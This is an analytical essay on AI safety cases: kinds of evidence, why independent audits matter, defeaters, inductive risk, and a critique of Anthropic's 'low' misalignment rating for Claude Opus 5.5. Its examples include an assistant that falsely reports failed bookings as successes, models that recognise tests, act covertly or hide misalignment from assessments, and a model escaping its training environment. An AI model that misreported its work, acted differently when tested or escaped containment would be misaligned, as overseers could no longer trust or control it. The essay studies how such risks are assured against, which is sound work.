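Lee and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence. A reader can judge each by asking what it predicts and what result would disprove the prediction.

| Kind of evidence | Example for the errand assistant | Prediction at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | An audit with failing booking pages | On new errands of the same sort, the assistant makes false reports after fewer than 2% of failures |
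| Comparative | The old and new assistants run the same errands | The new one makes at most half as many false reports |
| Risk-based | A simulation combines the rates of failed tasks, misread pages and false reports | The count after release falls between 40 and 90 per million replies |
| Expert-derived | Engineers estimate how likely each kind of fault is | About one in ten of the faults they rate at 10% turns up |
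| Formal | A proof about the program that checks confirmation numbers | No booking report without a number ever reaches a customer |
| Operational | Logs from the trial | Next month's customers see about the same rate as last month's |
| Mechanistic | Researchers find internal activity that represents a failed booking | Suppressing that activity makes the assistant report success more often |

The kinds of evidence overlap. For example, Lee and colleagues list formal proofs both separately and under mechanistic evidence. Some kinds are also easy to present without predicting anything. In one of their examples, an organisation accepts a system because its risk score of 0.18 is below the organisation's threshold of 0.25. Nobody can check the score until the organisation says what it expects to happen 18% of the time.

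A proof gives the strongest prediction in the table, since a single report without a confirmation number would refute it. The fault might then lie in a premise of the proof, or in a difference between the program the engineers analysed and the one they installed. But the proof covers less than a customer might think, because the program could work perfectly while the assistant books the wrong evening and passes on a genuine confirmation number.

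Operational evidence is the most direct for a claim about customers, but at most 10% of the studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed connect their claims to monitoring after release. If a safety case doesn't include this monitoring, developers have no planned way to find out that it was wrong.

### Why independence matters

Suppose the company has two audits, and each misses 30% of flaws. If the misses are independent, the second audit will also miss 30% of the flaws the first missed, so together they miss 9%. If both miss exactly the same flaws, the second audit adds nothing, and together they still miss 30%.

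Most pairs of audits probably fall somewhere between these two cases. Suppose no audit of this type can detect 20% of flaws, such as false reports that the assistant makes only to customers of real restaurants. Each audit misses all of these and, independently, one in eight of the rest, which again makes 30% in total. The table shows how much additional audits help.

| Flaws that no audit can see | Missed by one audit | By two | By three | By ten |
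|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 9% | 2.7% | 0.0006% |
| 10% | 30% | 14% | 11% | 10% |
| 20% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

If the shared blind spot is 20%, the company gets little from a third audit and almost nothing from the next seven. It would do better to spend the money on a different kind of evidence, such as a count from real customers.

The company can estimate the overlap by planting flaws, as it did to find the detection rate. If it plants 100 flaws and each audit misses 30, both audits should miss about 9 of the same flaws if they are independent. If they both miss the same 25, they share a large blind spot. This may be because the audits use the same grader, the same writers produced both sets of errands, or the AI models that ran them learned from much the same text. Lee and colleagues found that many safety cases do not say whether their pieces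 of evidence are independent, so readers cannot tell which row of the table applies.

### Independent checkers

An outside auditor who uses the company's own grader will miss the same false reports as the company, while two teams inside the company may have quite different blind spots. An outsider's advantage is having less reason to overlook a failure and being able to publish it.

Navaie's pilot found no independent verification in ten alignment papers, but its measure was harsh because most replications come after publication, too late for the paper to cite. A paper could still report an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its result. Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations or remaining risks in some depth, but this doesn't replace an independent check, because authors can list only the weaknesses they have noticed.

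The pilot also found adversarial or worst-case testing in only four papers: the three on red-teaming and safety evaluation, where people attack a system to find its faults, and the one on robustness. None of the four papers on training with human ratings or the two on interpretability reported such tests. With one coder and so few papers, the pattern is only suggestive, and Navaie is preparing a study of at least 30 papers with two coders. For any major safety claim, he wants at least one independent team to repeat the work to try to break it.

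### Recording how the argument could fail

A defeater is a reason an argument might fail, and a good safety case records its defeaters along with what the developer did about them. Philosophers distinguish rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a complaint from a customer who arrived to find no table. An undercutting defeater removes a reason for believing the claim without showing that it is false. If the auditor's errands had leaked into the training data, the assistant might still be honest, but the audit would no longer be evidence of that.

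Many defeaters come straight from the assumptions that the company declared before testing. Part of its record might look like this.

| Defeater | What the company found | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor's broken pages are easier to notice than real ones | The audit had no pages that freeze without a message | Added 40 such pages, and the assistant passed |
| The grader misses false lines in long summaries | It caught only 20% of planted ones | Removed long summaries from the release |
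| The assistant can tell test restaurants from real ones | A trained copy could tell them apart | Stopped counting the audit as evidence about customers |
| An update makes the assistant less honest | Nobody can know in advance | Will repeat the tests before each update |

The company resolved the first defeater with evidence and the second by giving up a feature. Because of the third, it can no longer use the audit as evidence, so the case must rely on what remains. If every entry in such a record ended with "resolved, no change needed", a reader could reasonably suspect that the company had recorded only the easy defeaters.

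People who write a safety case want it to succeed, so someone else should look for defeaters too. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators also review a "risk case", in which an opposing team argues that the system is dangerous and has to support its claims as well. They also want auditors to keep investigating after approval, and regulators to withdraw approval if new evidence invalidates the safety case.

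### The dispute over what the words mean

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argue that AI companies have adopted the language of safety engineering without its substance. They write that the industry has redefined terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" in ways that "hollow out assurance methodologies". They focus on military and other critical uses, where an official might approve a system because the familiar terms suggest that it meets familiar standards.

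Khlaaf and Myers West's most specific complaint is that Google DeepMind's framework uses a safety case to set the target, which reverses the usual order. In traditional engineering, society first sets a threshold by deciding how much risk it will accept, and the safety case then shows that a system meets it. They also object that developers make claims, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a figure or defining the words.

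Safety engineers use integrity levels to state how often a protective function may fail when it is needed. At level 1, the lowest, it may fail 1% to 10% of the time, and at level 4, the highest, 0.001% to 0.01%. The assistant's honesty about failure matters only when a task has failed, and the errand company's limit allows false reports after 2% of failed tasks, which is level 1. Measured across all replies, the same limit is 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%, which looks like level 4. The company could truthfully print either figure, so using the engineers' scale without their definitions would badly mislead people.

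People who write AI safety cases have replied only in part, and not directly. Lee and colleagues argue that the traditional methods do not fit AI systems. An aircraft's software follows a specification and stays fixed after certification, while a developer discovers what a language model can do only after training it, and a supplier may change the model without telling the companies that use it. These differences are a good reason to change the methods and keep updating the case, but the case should still include the threshold, because people can decide how many false prescription renewals they will tolerate without knowing how the assistant works.

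Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, accept part of the criticism. They cite Khlaaf on the pressure to work faster with less scrutiny, and add that AI can now write coherent documents that no human really understands. A safety case used to show that its authors understood the system, but it may no longer do so. They propose that whoever makes the decision should show that they can explain the case, reason about it, challenge it, revise it and use it to predict what will happen. For example, the manager of the errand company might have to predict, before seeing the result, how many false reports would get through with the confirmation program switched off, and should not approve the release if that prediction is wrong by a factor of 50.

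They tried the method on a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. One challenge to the plan for taking a scheming agent out of service was that code it had written might already be in robots that customers had bought. Working through such problems changed the design and the safety case as well as the paperwork. But they did not give the tests to real decision-makers, so nobody yet knows whether the tests can distinguish a manager who understands from one who has memorised the answers. The method also does not settle Khlaaf and Myers West's main question of who decides how much risk is acceptable.

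### Why past tests should count for the future

Suppose the company's safety case has no unresolved defeaters, and its assistant passed every severe test in March. A customer wants to know whether to trust the assistant in April. Wesley Salmon objected in *Rational Prediction* (1981) that corroboration in Popper's sense covers only past tests, while every decision depends on what will happen next.

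Popper had answered in *Objective Knowledge* (1972) that nobody should count on any theory being true, but that people who have to act should prefer the best-tested one. They have to choose something, he argued, and no choice is more rational than the theory that has stood up best to criticism. For Salmon, this does not explain the preference. If an assistant's test results in March are no evidence of how it will behave in April, then someone who chooses an untested assistant has made no mistake. Popper's advice makes sense only if systems that pass severe tests tend to do better afterwards than systems that fail them or never take them. That is an inductive assumption, and Popper, who rejected induction, later admitted that there might be a "whiff" of it in his position.

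Salmon seems to be right. Nobody has found a way to prove that the future will resemble the past without assuming it, but a company does not have to solve that problem to release an assistant. It needs only a much narrower assumption, which it should write down. In their outline of a trustworthiness argument, Clymer and colleagues state the assumption that the system will keep behaving as it did in evaluation throughout the deployment window, the period the case covers. They warn that this could fail if conditions differ from those in the tests or if the system receives rare inputs that the tests never included.

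The company can test parts of the premise by checking whether the assistant running in April is the version it tested in March, whether customers still ask for the same kinds of errand, and whether tasks still fail about as often. It can also look at its own record. If six of its last eight assistants passed their audits and then broke their limits with customers, passing an audit is a poor guide to how an assistant will behave in deployment, however thorough the audit was. When the deployment window ends, the company has to make the case again.

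### How much evidence is enough

Even with the inductive assumption, the evidence leaves some chance that the claim is false. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence alone cannot settle whether this chance is small enough. People who test a drug for a lethal amount of poison need to be much surer than people who check a batch of belt buckles for defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

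A simple rule shows how the cost of error sets the standard. Let p be the probability that the claim is false. Releasing the assistant has the lower expected cost if

p < D / (D + H)

where D is the cost of holding back a good assistant and H is the cost of releasing a bad one. If a bad release for restaurant bookings would cost four times as much as a needless delay, the company can release when p is below 20%. If a bad release for prescriptions would cost 199 times as much as a delay, p has to be below 0.5%.

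Suppose again that 10% of such assistants have a serious flaw, that an audit misses 30% of flaws, and that it raises a false alarm for 5% of sound assistants.

| Audits passed | Chance of a flaw if misses are independent | If all audits share a 20% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Two | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Three | 0.35% | 2.5% |

The same audit result can permit one use of the assistant and not another. One passed audit is enough for bookings. Prescriptions need three if the audits' misses are independent. If the audits share a blind spot, three passes still leave a 2.5% chance of a flaw, which is five times the limit for prescriptions, so the company needs another kind of evidence.

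Richard Jeffrey objected that scientists do not need to accept or reject anything, because they can report the probability and leave the decision to others. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability has to accept that the figure is right, which again requires deciding how much evidence is enough. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), showed that such decisions come up throughout a study. Pathologists who examined the same rat liver slides from a study of the pollutant dioxin disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Counting the doubtful slides as cancer catches more real cases but also produces more false alarms.

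The errand company's checkers face the same choice when the assistant writes "Your table should be all set" after a failed booking. For prescriptions, they should count doubtful replies as false, because missing a real failure does much more harm. They should also set this rule before they start counting, or the company could classify doubtful replies whichever way keeps it under the limit.

Someone also has to put a value on D and H. The company earns money from a release, while a customer suffers if the medicine does not arrive, so the company will be tempted to set H too low. Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis and held that in a democracy, technical experts measure the risk and society decides how much of it to accept. As Douglas argues, the two jobs cannot be separated completely, because measuring risk already involves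 choosing between errors. But a regulator could still set the limit and require the company to publish the choices it made while measuring. Clymer and colleagues want regulators to set lower limits on the probability of graver harms, and Navaie wants stronger evidence when the possible failure is more severe and harder to reverse.

### The verdict on Claude Opus 5.5

In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September 2026, Anthropic says that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "is low" and refers to the August 2026 risk report for the reasons.

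The rating had recently become less favourable. In the July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic relied on the finding that an earlier model, Fable 5, posed a "very low" alignment risk, and reported that Opus 5 showed no new alignment properties of concern. On 1 September, in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic changed the rating to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. The incidents were an undercutting defeater, meaning that they weakened the reasons for "very low" without contradicting it, since they were not catastrophes. Anthropic deserves credit for letting real events change its verdict. Anyone who still uses the July card should apply the change to Opus 5 as well, because its rating depended on Fable 5's.

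A reader cannot tell how large the change was, because neither rating has a number. Two claims in the Anthropic risk report show why this matters. Claim 3 is that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour, unknown to Anthropic, is "very unlikely". Claim 6 is that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If these phrases mean 2% and 60%, the chance of such misalignment without successful mitigation is 0.8%. If they mean 10% and 50%, it is 5%. These figures are illustrative, not Anthropic's, and the results overstate the danger, since a misaligned model might never attempt anything catastrophic. Still, Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe, and a reader cannot tell from these phrases whether the risk is anywhere near that.

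The four lines of evidence for Claim 3 may also not be independent. One is experience with earlier models, and another is the alignment assessment of the current ones. If earlier models had hidden their misalignment from Anthropic's assessments, both would fail. The experiments with deliberately adversarial training may be more independent, because the researchers know what the training was meant to produce. If each line of evidence would miss such misalignment 30% of the time, and the misses were independent, all four would miss it in 0.8% of cases. If each still missed 30% but all four shared a blind spot covering 20% of cases, that figure would rise to about 20%.

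Anthropic's list of limitations includes several defeaters. Besides the concern about models that recognise tests, Anthropic says that models might be better at acting covertly than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow larger. The first possibility would undercut Claim 1, that strong covert capabilities are unlikely, which is close to an inability argument. The second would undercut any comparison with earlier models. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. A reader who relied on this review would be using what Clymer and colleagues call a deference argument, and Claude could easily share blind spots with the models under review.

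Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model so far on an automated audit with thousands of simulated scenarios. It was much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to go beyond the limits it had been given. The audit now includes longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, though Anthropic says it still has limitations. Better scores than earlier models show improvement, but they don't show that the risk is acceptable. The model's awareness of being tested may also have affected its choices in the simulated scenarios.

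METR and another outside evaluator, Frontier Design, tested the model before release, which is more independent checking than any paper in Navaie's pilot reported. The system card says that the results of outside testing matched Anthropic's conclusion about the model's ability to do AI research, which is a separate question from misalignment. To count the outside tests as support for "low", readers would need to know what the testers looked for and how often they would have found it if it were present.

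Zvi calls Anthropic's assessments of these risk categories "a function of vibes", although he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good, and he tentatively accepted the same "low" rating for Mythos 5.2 in November. That seems a fair description of the verdict on Opus 5.5. The verdict is an expert judgement with a published argument and a list of ways it could be wrong, so it deserves more trust than a bare assurance. But if the claim were false, there is a substantial chance the tests would have missed it, so they corroborate it only weakly. The verdict would be more useful if Anthropic gave a range of probabilities, the period it covers, and the results that would raise the rating by one level.

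### Safety cases for training runs

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs (those that produce the most capable models) can continue. Most work on safety cases is about releasing models, though Clymer and colleagues say developers could adapt their framework to decisions about further training. Midway through a run, a developer has no customers using the system and no finished model to audit, so it would have little direct evidence for a claim about how the final system will behave.

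A claim about the run itself would be easier to test. The developer could say that no copy of the model will reach a computer outside the training environment over the next 14 days. Outside testers could try to break out of the environment beforehand, engineers could prove some properties of the barriers, and records of network traffic could refute the claim within hours. The developer could also register a prediction about the next checkpoint, for example that its score on a test of hacking ability will rise by no more than 5 points. If the score rose by 20, the developer would have to pause the run and explain why before continuing.

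Such a rule makes sense when a run might produce something the developer could not contain, because an escaped model might do irreversible damage, while a needless pause loses computing time and perhaps a lead over competitors. Pausing would gain little in a run that could not plausibly produce anything so dangerous, so the rule should depend on what the model can already do.

Khlaaf and Myers West's criticism applies especially here. If the developer sets the threshold, writes the risk case and approves it within a few days, the requirement may produce documents without stopping any run that should be stopped. A regulator could set the threshold before the run begins and let an outside team write the case. One way to test the rule would be to check whether it stopped any runs over several years and many runs.
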